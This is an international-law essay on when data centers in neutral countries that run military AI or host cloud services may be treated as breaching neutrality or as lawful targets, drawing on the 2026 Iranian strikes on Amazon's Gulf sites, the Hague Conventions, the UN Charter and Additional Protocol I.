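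**Live targeting support.** A's drones send video to a model in H, which returns a list of targets within seconds. This is the clearest breach of the four if H knows and does nothing, because A is using neutral territory to conduct its attacks. Article 3 forbids A to set up even a radio mast in H to communicate with its troops, and a targeting system helps them considerably more. A would therefore seem to have a weak case if it objected that Rules 151 and 152 cover acts of war by cyber means, and that the act of war here is a missile strike elsewhere.

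This workload is also more likely than most to end up in a third country. Sending data a long way causes delays, so armed forces have a reason to run AI close to the fighting. Just Security notes that the Pentagon generally requires cloud contractors to store its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, but an authorised official can make exceptions.

**Training a frontier model.** A company from A trains a general-purpose model in H, and A's armed forces may use it later. Training fits the factory analogy well because the finished model can leave H before anyone uses it in the war. H would then have no duty under Article 7 to stop the company, even if the model counted as war material.

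Whether a general-purpose model counts as war material depends on the definition. Tang would count any item that could tangibly affect the military conduct of the war, and lists AI tools for targeting and logistics among the things that could help a belligerent. On that test, a general-purpose model could count before A's forces have ever used it, if it could give them real military help. Switzerland's War Material Act is narrower. It covers equipment that is specifically designed or modified for combat and that civilians do not generally use, which would exclude a general-purpose model. Article 7 would let H leave the company alone on either definition, so a state that wants to stop a rival's training run, as MAIM envisages, gets little help from neutrality law even in wartime. That state would have a stronger case if A's defence ministry had commissioned the model as a weapon.

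### How much must the host know?

Read literally, Article 5 makes H responsible for violations on its territory whether or not it knew of them. Cordey and Kohler describe the duty to prevent violations as absolute on land and relative at sea, where a neutral has to do only what its means allow. The host of a large cloud would find the literal standard very hard to meet, because it may have thousands of customers and know little about what they are computing.

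States that have addressed the point have moved towards the naval standard. Austria holds that a neutral state must end belligerent activities that it knows or should know about. It rejects a duty for neutrals to know at all times what other states are doing on their networks, because that would require excessive monitoring and might violate human rights. Costa Rica also limits the duty to what the host state knows or should know, and to the means reasonably available to it.

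B can therefore strengthen its case by telling H what it has found. Once B sends credible evidence that a named customer is running targeting software at a named site, H can no longer plead ignorance and would at least have to question the operator. B may be reluctant to share this evidence because doing so could expose its spies. But a general statement that the cloud company works for A's armed forces would give H little information about what is happening on its own territory. Most of Iran's public statements about Amazon were of this kind.

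The "should have known" standard is more demanding for a government that is closely involved in the project. If H's officials approve each large customer, or have negotiated a right to inspect the site, they will find it harder to claim that they didn't know A's air force was using it.

### Does it matter who owns the data center?

Many governments that want frontier data centers are also paying for them. Whether H's ownership matters depends on what the data center is compared to. If it is like a telegraph line, ownership changes nothing, because Article 8 covers cables that belong to the neutral state as well as private ones, and most telegraph networks on land were state monopolies in 1907. If it is like a base, H has to stop A's military use whoever owns the building. Ownership matters most if the data center is like a munitions factory, because Convention XIII forbids H's government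 from making a sale that a private company could make freely.

A state-owned company can build a data center without supplying computing. If H's wealth fund owns the halls and leases them to a foreign cloud company, the fund supplies buildings, power and cooling, none of which is obviously war material. The same is true of the land and energy in Ghalibaf's warning. But if a state company sells processor time directly to A's air force on the government's instructions, H is much closer to supplying A's war effort.

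Tang argues that because Article 6 of Convention XIII bans indirect supply "in any manner", H could breach neutrality without being the original supplier, by facilitating or even approving a private supply. Her main example is Microsoft's warnings to Ukraine about Russian cyberattacks. The US government endorsed and helped coordinate this work, and she thinks its involvement probably breached neutrality, although the United States might be able to justify the breach as a response to Russian aggression.

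If taken very far, this reading would leave Article 7 with little effect, because governments now license most arms exports and so in some sense approve them. Tang accepts that licensing alone does not show partiality. A reasonable middle position is that H may let a private data center operate under its ordinary laws, but risks breaching neutrality if H recruits A's armed forces as a customer, subsidises their use of it or gives them priority.

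A's ownership of a data center in H is also a poor reason for B to treat it as part of A, as an arbitration that ended in 1923 shows. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, US forces cut submarine cables at Manila, then under Spanish rule. The cables belonged to a British company, and Britain was neutral. Britain later claimed the cost of repairs on the company's behalf, but the tribunal rejected the claim because a belligerent was entitled to cut its enemy's communications, even if a neutral company owned the cables.

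A data center in H that belongs to a company from A is the reverse of the Manila case, in which the cables' owner came from a neutral state but the cables lacked the protection of neutral territory. The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, another CCDCOE project, defines neutral cyber infrastructure by its location and includes civilian infrastructure that a party to the conflict owns in neutral territory. The servers in H therefore have the protection of neutral territory even though their owner comes from a belligerent state. A server room that A's armed forces own and run in H would not fit that part of the definition because it would not be civilian, and Article 3 might forbid it altogether.

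### Is strict neutrality still binding?

All of this assumes that H must be neutral if it stays out of the war. Supporters of non-belligerency deny that. On their view, H could openly lend its own computers to A if B had attacked A.

States have often acted as if they may support one side in a war without joining the fighting. Several gave the American-led coalition logistical or other support in Iraq in 2003 without fighting, and many have armed Ukraine since 2022. Supporters of this view also cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows a host state to go to war alongside an attacked state in collective self-defence. It would be strange, they argue, if the host could lawfully bomb the attacker's airfields but could not rent the attacked state a server.

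Tang answers that Article 51 is an exception to the ban on force and does not regulate help that falls short of force. A state that relies on it to fight becomes a party to the war and is no longer neutral, so the right to fight does not imply a right to help while staying neutral. This makes the two bodies of law consistent, but the result is still strange, since H may join the fighting but may not help without fighting. The best defence of the rule is probably practical. A state that has to join the war in order to help will think harder about it, and fewer states will support other states' wars at little risk to themselves.

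Her argument from state practice is more convincing. The governments that armed Ukraine said they were supporting its self-defence, but most did not explain how this affected their duties as neutrals, so their conduct does little to establish a new customary rule. Joanna Jarose, whom Tang quotes, found that only a fraction of states, mostly Western, had adopted qualified neutrality over Ukraine, while Africa, Central America and most of Asia stayed strictly neutral. Even Schmid, who thinks neutrality is optional, describes the practice as inconsistent.

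Some of the evidence for strict neutrality is weak too. Austria, Ireland and Malta cited their neutrality when they abstained from the European Union's vote to finance lethal aid to Ukraine. But all three have long-standing national policies of neutrality, so their abstention shows little about what other states are obliged to do. The German judgment of 2005 is better evidence, because Germany is a NATO member with no such policy.

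The strict duties probably still bind states that stay out of a war, because the case that custom has abolished them is incomplete. The two views differ little in practice when aggression is clear. Tang accepts that a neutral may be able to give proportionate help to the victim of a grave breach such as aggression, as a collective countermeasure. This is an otherwise unlawful response to a wrong done to someone else. She acknowledges that the law on such countermeasures is still developing. On Tang's approach, H would have to justify its help and keep it proportionate, whereas a supporter of non-belligerency would say that H needs no excuse.

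The gap is wider when no authority has settled who the aggressor is, as in the Gulf war, where the Security Council did not rule on the opening American and Israeli strikes. A Gulf government that wanted to lend computing to the American campaign as a non-belligerent would have had to show that the United States was a victim of aggression or was helping one. If it was wrong, it would have been assisting an aggressor, which even supporters of optional neutrality consider unlawful.

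For most commercial data centers, H does not need to settle this dispute. Even under strict neutrality, H may leave a private cloud open to the public and may probably let a private company train a general-purpose model. The dispute matters when H's government supplies the computing itself, or when it learns that A is directing attacks from a site in H and decides to let them continue.

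## When may a belligerent use force on the host's territory?

Suppose H learns that A is directing air strikes from a data center in H and lets them continue, and B wants to destroy the building. The older law of neutrality sometimes allows B to do so because H has failed in its duty, but under the UN Charter, H's breach alone does not justify the use of force.

### Self-help

Self-help is force that a belligerent uses on neutral territory to end its enemy's unlawful use of that territory, when the neutral state cannot or will not stop it. HPCR (2014), a Harvard research programme, published a modern version of the rule on self-help in its manual on air and missile warfare. Rule 168 sets three conditions: A's use of H's territory must be a serious violation of neutrality, B must have no "feasible and timely alternative", and B may use only the force necessary to end the violation.

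The requirement of a serious violation rules out force against many data centers. The 1907 rules probably allow H to let a private company train a general-purpose model, and if so, B has no violation to end. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts also accepted an exception to Rule 167 for public networks, though it is unclear whether this covers a commercial cloud, where each customer rents private space. B has a much easier case if a data center is used for live targeting, because Rule 171 forbids belligerents to use neutral territory as a base for "attack, targeting, or intelligence purposes".

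B should normally complain to H before using force, because H can order a cloud company to close an account more easily than it can evict a foreign garrison. The UK government's military manual requires this in neutral waters, where the injured belligerent must notify the neutral state and give it a reasonable time to act. The belligerent may then use force only if the violation seriously and immediately threatens its security.

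The limit on the amount of force is also a problem for B. If A moves its targeting software from H to a data center at home, it no longer misuses H's territory, and B has everything self-help entitles it to, even though the air strikes continue. If the software stays in H, B would still have to explain why it bombed the whole building instead of disabling A's servers with a cyber operation.

The U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) has a similar rule, again for neutral waters. *The U.S.-Iran War* (Kudrin, 2026) quotes it as allowing self-help "when the neutral State cannot or will not enforce its inviolability".

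Britain used force in neutral Norway's waters in February 1940. The German supply ship *Altmark* was carrying about 300 captured British seamen through those waters, and Norwegian officers had let it pass without finding them. A British destroyer followed the ship into a fjord, and a boarding party freed the prisoners. Norway protested that Britain had violated its neutrality, and Britain replied that Norway had failed to enforce it. The operation is a good example of limited force because it was brief and had one aim, but lawyers still disagree about whether the ship's passage was unlawful.

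In 1970 American and South Vietnamese troops entered Cambodia, which claimed to be neutral, to destroy bases that North Vietnamese forces were using for the war in South Vietnam. Cambodia had been unable to remove those forces. American lawyers cited the old neutrality rule, but the United States reported the operation to the Security Council as collective self-defence. Neither this case nor the *Altmark* case is good evidence that self-help survives as a separate right to use force, because the *Altmark* case predates the Charter and the United States did not rely on neutrality law alone in Cambodia.

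### What the Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects H's territory even if H has breached its duties as a neutral, so B can use force there only with H's consent, Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. If A has attacked B, B has a right of self-defence against A, but H has not attacked anyone.

Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, draws a test from *Oil Platforms*, a 2003 judgment of the International Court of Justice about American attacks on Iranian oil installations in the 1980s. Under this test, a state that claims self-defence must identify the specific attacks it is answering and show how its target was connected to them. Khachatryan accepts that Iran's missiles at American bases in Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE struck military objectives, but finds no theory of self-defence that covers Iran's strikes on a gas complex in Abu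 Dhabi or a hotel in Dubai.

By that standard, the strikes on the Amazon sites would be unlawful unless Iran could show what role the sites played in the American campaign. If Fars was right that Iran hit the Bahrain site to find out whether it had a military role, Iran could not have shown a connection to the campaign when it fired.

Just Security's *Aggression by the United States and Israel, Misdirected Self-Defense by Iran* calls the American and Israeli campaign illegal, but argues that Iran could not lawfully strike US bases that had played no part in it. It cites Iran's own argument to the International Court of Justice in 1993 that a victim may hit the forces invading it, but that striking the aggressor's bases "in a quite different part of the world" would be illegitimate. In 2026 Iran told the Security Council that all the hostile forces' bases, facilities and assets in the region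 were legitimate targets.

Iran could reply that striking idle bases presses the aggressor to stop, or keeps the units there from joining the fighting later. Just Security considers these benefits too remote to override the rights of a state that has attacked no one. Iran's argument would be even weaker for a commercial data center, which has no troops to join the fighting later.

### Which law prevails?

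The textual argument for the Charter rests on Article 103, which gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. According to Kudrin, the British military manual says that the Charter has "to a large extent, superseded" the traditional law of neutrality. *Use of force against neutral ships outside territorial waters*, a journal article, similarly argues that self-defence gives no right to use force against third states or their ships, even in operations that the law of armed conflict may permit. The few relevant cases it found drew widespread protests from other states.

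The case for self-help is mostly practical. If B could never strike in H, A could wage war from there in safety. Kudrin writes that a belligerent in this position must either hit its enemy and risk violating the Charter, or accept the military consequences of operations its enemy runs from a supposedly neutral state. States have also kept the rule in their manuals long after 1945. The British manual contains both a self-help rule and the statement about the Charter, so Britain presumably thought the two were compatible.

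They can be compatible if self-help is part of the test of necessity in self-defence. On this view, A's armed attack gives B the right to use force, and H's failure to stop A explains why B needs to use that force in H. B would still have to show that it had no timely alternative and used no more force than necessary. This seems the best reading, since it gives B some recourse when A operates from H, without making H's breach of neutrality a justification for war.

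Neutrality law gave both belligerents the same right of self-help, including the one that had started the war, but the UN Charter gives a right of self-defence only to the victim of an armed attack. If B is the aggressor, it has no right to bomb the data center in H, even if A is using the center to direct strikes on B's army, and must instead end its own attack.

The Security Council may never identify the aggressor. Khachatryan argues that the United States' veto prevented it from doing so in the Iran war, and that both sides have since returned to "self-help". He means that each state defends its interests as it sees fit, a looser use of the term than neutrality lawyers make. He understands why states act this way but insists that doing so is unlawful.

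### Four scenarios for Gulf bases

Redaelli and Bultrini's *Gulf States and Iran* sets out what Iran could lawfully do about American bases in the Gulf, depending on what the bases and their hosts were doing. It assumes that the American and Israeli campaign was an act of aggression. If the campaign was lawful, Iran had no right of self-defence in any of the scenarios.

If the host closes the American bases on its territory and keeps out of the war, Iran may not use any force there. Redaelli and Bultrini think closing the bases was unrealistic for the Gulf states, which would have had to shut installations that their defence treaties protect and intern the American forces in them.

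American troops, weapons and fuel pass through supporting bases, but no attack starts there. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, the host of such a base may be responsible for helping the United States commit a wrong. Redaelli and Bultrini think the host's knowledge is easy to establish because the campaign was so public and so many international lawyers condemned it. They are more cautious about the link between the help and the wrong, since tolerating a base under an old treaty is different from arranging supplies for particular strikes. Kudrin notes that scholars require a meaningful contribution and actual knowledge, not just that the host should have known.

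Even if the host is responsible, Iran may not bomb it. Iran may demand that the host stop and pay compensation, and may take countermeasures short of force, such as suspending a treaty with it. If Iran attacks anyway, the host may defend itself despite its own wrongdoing.

**Launching bases.** The United States launches attacks from the bases with the host's permission. Under Article 3(f) of the UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression, a state commits aggression if it places its territory at another state's disposal and allows that state to use it for aggression against a third state. Hosting a base or signing a defence treaty is not enough, because the other state must actually use the territory for such aggression.

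An act of aggression does not automatically give its victim a right of self-defence against the state that committed it. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from less grave ones. It also said that giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may be unlawful. If lending territory to an aggressor is similar, the host has acted wrongfully but has not itself made an armed attack.

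Anthony (2026), in *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence*, cites another scholar for the opposite reading of *Nicaragua*, in which logistical support is part of the definition of an armed attack. This reading is hard to reconcile with the judgment, which left such support out of the definition. But the Court was discussing help to rebels and did not decide what follows when one state lends another an airfield.

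Redaelli and Bultrini avoid the problem by looking at the base instead of the host. They argue that Iran may strike the base as part of its self-defence against the United States if disabling it would materially impede the continuing attacks. The force must match what that base contributes to the attacks. Strikes on other infrastructure in the host state would need a "separate and much more demanding assessment".

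A host that allows such launches is not necessarily a party to the war. Russia launched part of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine from Belarus, with Belarusian consent, and fired missiles from there. Redaelli and Bultrini think Article 3(f) clearly applied. But an expert mission set up under the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that serving as a staging ground did not by itself make Belarus a party to the armed conflict. Redaelli and Bultrini also report a broader theory, under which a state becomes a party once it knowingly contributes to operations that harm the enemy and is closely involved in the joint decisions behind them.

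If the host's own personnel help plan strikes on Iran, supply targeting data or fly support missions, its conduct may be a direct use of force. If its forces take part in attacks, the host has itself attacked Iran. A host that approves targets or directs missions may also be responsible under Article 17, which concerns control over another state's wrongful act. Iran may then use force in self-defence against the host, and the host's military assets can become lawful targets.

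### The same scenarios for a data center

Redaelli and Bultrini wrote about bases and did not discuss servers. The table applies their scenarios to a data center in H, assuming that A is the aggressor and has attacked B.

| Scenario | Data center equivalent | What B may do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | H keeps A's armed forces off the servers | No countermeasures and no force |
| Supporting | A's forces use the servers for supply records or stored intelligence | Protest; countermeasures if H itself knowingly helps A's aggression; no force |
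| Launching | A's forces direct strikes or cyberattacks from the servers | Perhaps force against the data center, if B's self-defence requires it |
| Host taking part | H's own personnel select targets or run the attacks with A | Self-defence against H, within the limits of necessity and proportionality |

The ban on force in the first two rows also applies well to data centers. The ban depends on whether H, or anyone operating from its territory, has attacked B, and storing fuel records for A's air force on a server is no more an attack than storing the fuel in a depot. H may also find it easier to close a data center to A's forces than to close a base, since it has no foreign troops to remove, but B would find it harder to check that A's forces had stopped using it.

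H's responsibility for aiding A is less certain with a data center than with a military base. A host government signs a basing treaty with another government, but it may have only approved a data center's construction and connected it to the grid. A private company's sale of computing is not normally an act of the state, so B would have a stronger claim if H's government arranged the contract for A's military or supplied the computers itself. The claim that H would become responsible merely by letting a sale continue after B complained is conjecture, though H might still breach its separate duties as a neutral.

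Article 3(f) also fits a data center badly. It covers territory that H has placed at another state's disposal, but H has placed an ordinary commercial site at a company's disposal. A closed computing site that H gave to A's defence ministry under a treaty would fit the text much better.

It can also be unclear where an attack from a data center begins. If an AI agent on servers in H breaks into B's power grid, the attack starts fairly literally in H. If the servers only choose targets for aircraft that take off from A, the attack starts at A's airfields, and the data center is a launch site only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since Redaelli and Bultrini include command and support functions in their test for bases, but no court has adopted it.

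The test also requires that disabling the site would materially impede the attacks. A can't move an airfield, but it may be able to restart its software in another country within minutes. The more easily A can do that, the less B gains from bombing the site in H, and the weaker B's claim of necessity. That claim is stronger if the software has to run close to the fighting to avoid delays, or if A has no spare capacity elsewhere.

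The last scenario applies well to data centers when H's soldiers or intelligence officers do the work. Redaelli and Bultrini report that the ICRC treats intelligence for immediate use in attacks as support that can make a state a party to the conflict. The case is much weaker when technicians at a state-owned cloud company keep the cooling running, even if some of the customers are military. Even if H entered the war, the law of armed conflict would still require B to show that each data center it targets is a military objective.

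The public record does not show that the launching scenario applied to the Amazon sites. On that evidence, Iran had no right under the UN Charter to attack them, even if the war against it was illegal.

### Were the Gulf states outside the war?

The Gulf governments said they were neutral. The UAE promised not to let anyone use its territory, airspace or waters for hostile military action against Iran, and not to give such action logistical support. Saudi Arabia had told Iran much the same about its territory and airspace a month before the war, and Kuwait made a similar statement. Around the start of July, Bahrain's foreign minister told the Security Council that his country was "not a party to any conflict" and had suffered 808 missile and drone attacks since February, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*.

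Iran's representative answered that Iran had aimed at American military facilities and that the bases made their hosts vulnerable. A few weeks earlier, Iran's foreign ministry claimed that its Gulf neighbours had a "legal and moral responsibility" to prevent American and Israeli strikes (AFP, *Iran says Gulf nations have 'responsibility' to halt US, Israeli strikes*, 2026).

Kudrin doubts that the declarations have legal effect. The American command center at Al Udeid in Qatar and the army headquarters at Camp Arifjan in Kuwait were in place before the war and could support operations as soon as it began. A host can forbid offensive use of such a base but has few practical ways to enforce the ban. Even its air defence is hard to separate from the American campaign, since an interceptor that protects Qatar may also protect American refuelling aircraft. Kudrin still thinks a host remains neutral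 if it actually prevents offensive use.

Lottaz, in *Gulf Limbo*, goes much further and argues that by hosting the bases, the Gulf monarchies had lost their neutrality before the first strike. He suggests that they may have become co-belligerents, and compares them with Panama, which leased territory to the United States for military use during the Second World War. But Panama had also declared war on the Axis powers, so its case is weak evidence about a host that insists it is at peace. Belarus is a closer comparison, and the expert mission did not consider it a party to the conflict.

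It is also unclear whether American forces used the bases to attack Iran. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, told Middle East Eye that no American attacks had come from the Gulf states' territory. A former Pakistani law minister wrote in Dawn's *Legal vs political neutrality* (2026) that American forces had used many of the bases for attacks on Iran. He argued that the hosts should still not be held responsible, because they might not have known about the attacks in advance or in detail. A government could make that argument more easily about a data center, where military use is harder to see.

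Article 2(4) still protects a host that has lost its neutrality, so Lottaz's argument about neutrality proves less than he suggests, though it may well be right.

In May, two of the states' claims not to be parties became much harder to defend. Mint's *How secret UAE and Saudi strikes on Iran shattered an uneasy coexistence* reported that both had bombed Iran after Iran attacked them. Its unnamed sources said the UAE began its strikes in the first week of the war and coordinated them with Israel and the United States. If that is true, the UAE was a party to an armed conflict with Iran, whatever its government said, though it could still have been acting lawfully in self-defence. The UAE's strikes cannot justify Iran's earlier ones, because a state cannot claim self-defence against a response that its own attack provoked.

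### Whose self-defence does an attack trigger?

H is the obvious victim of an attack on a data center in H. In its March resolution, the UN Security Council treated the host states as the victims of Iran's armed attacks. In November, after another attack aimed at an American base, Kuwait again reserved the right to take all necessary measures, according to *Iran fires at Kuwait, widening strikes after US hit Iranian island* (2026).

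H may defend itself against B's strike only if the strike was unlawful. Khachatryan points out that no state may defend itself against an act of self-defence. If A's forces were running an attack on B from the data center and B lawfully struck it to stop them, H would have no right to strike back.

A might claim to be a victim too, because its company owned the building. The closest argument is Anthony's, that an attack on a foreign military base is partly an attack on the state that holds it, because basing agreements often give that state wide powers over the site. The strength of this claim depends on the agreement, since the rights range from full British sovereignty over two areas in Cyprus to much more limited rights elsewhere. A cloud company normally has no such powers. It owns or rents property under H's law, and A has no more authority over the site than over a hotel its citizens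 own in H.

The *Oil Platforms* judgment supports the same conclusion. The United States complained of attacks on several ships, including one that was American-owned but flew another country's flag. The Court said that an attack on that ship was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned it. Buildings have no flag, but by the same reasoning a missile that hits an American company's data center in Bahrain is an attack on Bahrain. A can still seek compensation for its company through diplomatic channels. Its claim to self-defence would be stronger if its own armed forces ran the site and B attacked them there.

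A can also use force in collective self-defence of H, but under the *Nicaragua* judgment H must first declare that it is the victim of an armed attack and ask for help. So even if a company from A loses a data center worth billions of dollars, A may have no right to respond with force unless H requests it.

Even H's request may not justify A's use of force if A started the war. Just Security accepts that Britain could shoot down drones aimed at Gulf states that had asked for protection. But it argues that the United States could not use force against Iran on their behalf, because self-defence must be necessary and the United States could end Iran's attacks on the Gulf by ending its own attack on Iran. This argument assumes that Iran would then have stopped. That seems plausible if Iran was retaliating, but less so if it was trying to gain control of the Strait of Hormuz. If Iran had continued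 after the United States stopped, the Gulf states' requests for American help would have had a much stronger legal basis.

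## Is the data center itself a lawful target?

Even if B has no right to use force in H, its commanders must follow the law of armed conflict when they decide whether to hit the data center there, because that law binds aggressors and victims alike. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, analysing the Amazon strikes for Just Security in March 2026, concluded that Iran started an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by bombarding them, so the targeting rules applied to its strikes there.

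Even if B's whole attack was already illegal, hitting an unlawful target is a second violation, and different people may have to answer for it. Governments decide to go to war, but an officer who orders an attack on a civilian building may commit a war crime.

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined it, but its definition of a military objective also binds states through custom. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Military objectives*, the ICRC regards the definition as customary law in all armed conflicts.

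### Use, purpose and advantage

Under Article 52(2) of the protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Everything else is a civilian object. Schmitt emphasises in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 Just Security primer, that the law has no intermediate category for "critical" or "essential" infrastructure.

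A data center will usually qualify as a lawful target, if at all, through its use or purpose. "Nature" covers objects such as warplanes, which are military even when idle, and Schmitt excludes civilian infrastructure from this category. Location could matter if the data center stood inside a secure military area, an example Moffet and Travers give in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*.

"Use" means the data center's current function. If it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs targeting software, it plainly contributes to military action. Klonowska and Schmitt consider this threshold fairly low. In their example, a data center falls below it if it holds only personnel records for civilian employees, such as park rangers, who have nothing to do with military capabilities.

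A data center in Tehran is a harder case. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that a strike on 11 March hit a site linked to Bank Sepah that held salary data for the IRGC. Unlike park rangers, the IRGC fights, but its payroll supports the fighting only indirectly. The Pentagon's law of war manual does not require a target's contribution to military action to be "direct" or "proximate", so the payroll might count. A study group of the International Law Association required a "proximate nexus" with the fighting, which a payroll probably lacks.

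After Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex in October, the humanitarian lawyer Kubo Mačák explained that hosting bot networks or propaganda accounts does not by itself make a data center a lawful target, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

"Purpose" means intended future use. B does not have to wait until A's air force moves in, but it needs evidence that would lead a reasonable commander to conclude that the air force will. Schmitt rules out relying on speculation, worst-case assumptions or the mere possibility of conversion. Without that limit, B could attack almost any data center, because a new tenant could bring in military software overnight. Ukraine also struck a data center under construction for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Ukraine would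 need evidence of a planned military use there, as Iran would if it carried out Rezaei's threat.

Destroying the building must offer a concrete military advantage. Schmitt does not count economic or psychological gains, or the general aim of pressing an enemy to give up. He acknowledges that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission blurred this rule when it described pressure to end a war as an evident military advantage. If Iran hit Amazon's data centers to hurt the Gulf and American economies, as CNN suggested, that aim alone would not make them lawful targets.

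The United States takes a broader view of what contributes to military action, which includes "war-sustaining" industries, such as oil exports that fund the enemy's war. Most states reject this view because nearly every productive business in a country at war could qualify. The American view also puts American cloud companies at risk, since an enemy could try to use it to justify attacking any of their sites that earns enough money.

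### Contracts, past training and backups

A company's contract with a military does not make its data centers military objectives. Klonowska and Schmitt hold that B may lawfully attack a data center only if that particular building serves the military or is certain to do so in the future.

*Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Khachatryan, Lieber Institute, 2026) makes the same argument about a Russian online retailer. Ukrainian drones struck more than 20 Wildberries warehouses in the summer of 2026. Ukraine first said that the warehouses it had hit supplied drone components, but later defended the campaign by pointing to what the company sold. Khachatryan objects that separate warehouses are separate targets, and that what unites them "is a shareholder". Evidence about some warehouses may help a commander judge another, but the commander needs more of it as the network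 grows. Iran's lists of technology firms have the same flaw of grouping targets by owner.

Past training is not enough to make a data center a lawful target either. The Intercept considered an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana whose chips helped to train Claude, the model that American forces reportedly used to speed up air strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told the outlet that the site's status depends on what it is doing at the time of the attack. It could be a target if it is fine-tuning the model for military operations, for example to classify objects better. But if the training is over, the armed forces already have the model, and bombing the data center would not take it away from them.

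Backups reduce what B gains from a strike. On 23 September 2026 a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. The figures come from a Scientific American report relayed by Interfax-Ukraine. An air force with similar arrangements would lose little if B destroyed one site.

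Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies of military data still gives a definite advantage, but a small one, which matters when B weighs it against civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), appears to disagree, and maintains that an attacker must assess the advantage independently of any backups. The two positions are compatible if UNIDIR means only that backups do not stop a building from being a military objective. If it means that B may ignore backups altogether, its view is hard to reconcile with the words "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If B knows that A's software will restart elsewhere within a minute, it is doubtful that B gains any definite advantage.

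Copies of data do not replace lost processors, however. If A's forces need hundreds of specialised chips near the fighting and have no others available, B could gain a lot by destroying the data center, even if every file is backed up in Frankfurt.

### The Amazon sites

Amazon and three other companies share a Pentagon cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, and much of the computing for it is done in dedicated buildings. According to The Intercept, Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, with data centers in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, and Oracle has Pentagon sites in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon also offers Pentagon-only regions but does not publish their locations. Kalpouzos would treat any center that supports the contract as a lawful target.

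The sites Iran hit were in Amazon cloud regions that served banks and delivery apps. This makes military use less likely but does not rule it out. Google, for example, says the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and isolated networks, depending on how sensitive the data is.

The American rule on where contractors may store military data also makes it less likely that the Amazon sites held such data. The sites were not on US bases, so the Pentagon would have had to give special permission to keep its data there. Klonowska and Schmitt know of no such permission and doubt that the Pentagon would readily give it for classified data. They think American forces, if they used the sites at all, more likely used them to run AI close to the fighting. Running a model can require storing less data than keeping an intelligence archive, but it would still involve sending military information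 to the site.

The American rule does not bind the armed forces of Israel, the UAE or Bahrain. Since Iran was also in an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain, those two states' own military use of the sites would also count toward making the sites lawful targets. The public record contains no evidence of that use either.

The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat an object as civilian. The Pentagon's manual requires commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Klonowska and Schmitt do not think commanders need absolute certainty. How much doubt is acceptable depends partly on how valuable the target is and how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong. A mistake about a cloud region that hosts many banks' systems would harm many civilians, so Iran needed good evidence that its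 target was a military objective.

The Fars report implied that Iran struck first and looked for evidence afterwards, which it could not lawfully do. Klonowska and Schmitt suspect that Iran really attacked because the United States or another enemy might have been using the sites. If so, the legality of the strikes depends on what Iran knew when it fired.

They conclude that the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no armed forces were using the sites and none were almost certain to do so later. If armed forces were using the sites in a way that helped military operations, they consider the sites military objectives, but say too little is public to judge whether the civilian harm was excessive. Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes.

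Iran has not published evidence about any particular site, so the presumption of civilian status weighs against Iran. The March strikes were probably unlawful, though intelligence Iran has kept secret could change that assessment.

Iran has an even weaker case for the July strike on Bahrain. The AWS region there had been offline since April, and a military objective becomes civilian again when its military use ends and there is no good reason to expect that use to resume. Unless part of the site was still running separately for some armed force, Iran needed evidence that an armed force would later use it. Retaliation for Darkhovin does not make the site a lawful target, because retaliation is not a military advantage.

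### Should civilian servers count?

A dual-use facility serves both civilian and military users. Once military use makes a building a military objective, most lawyers treat the whole building as the target. They assess each building separately, so if A's forces use one building on a campus, the buildings next to it remain civilian. This limit matters for Amazon's cloud, in which even a single availability zone may consist of several buildings.

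Lawyers disagree about whether B must consider harm to civilian servers inside a building it may attack. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a single military objective if B cannot attack only part of it. B then doesn't have to count damage to the civilian servers when it assesses whether civilian harm would be excessive and what precautions it must take. The ICRC and many other lawyers hold that B must still weigh the harm to any part of the building that it can identify as purely civilian.

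Suppose a hall in H contains 10,000 servers. A's forces use 500 of them to direct drones, and the other 9,500 serve shops, a bank and a hospital. Six technicians work there at night. B plans to hit the hall with a missile and expects the fire to destroy everything inside.

| Expected harm | Does it count on the American and Israeli view? | Does it count on the ICRC's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of the 9,500 civilian servers | No | Yes |
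| Permanent loss of the bank's data | No | Disputed, because lawyers disagree about whether data is an object |
| Deaths of technicians in the hall | Yes | Yes |
| Blast damage to a civilian warehouse next door | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths of patients because the hospital's systems fail | Yes, if B can foresee them | Yes, if B can foresee them |
| Two days without mobile payments | No, unless physical harm follows | No, unless physical harm follows |

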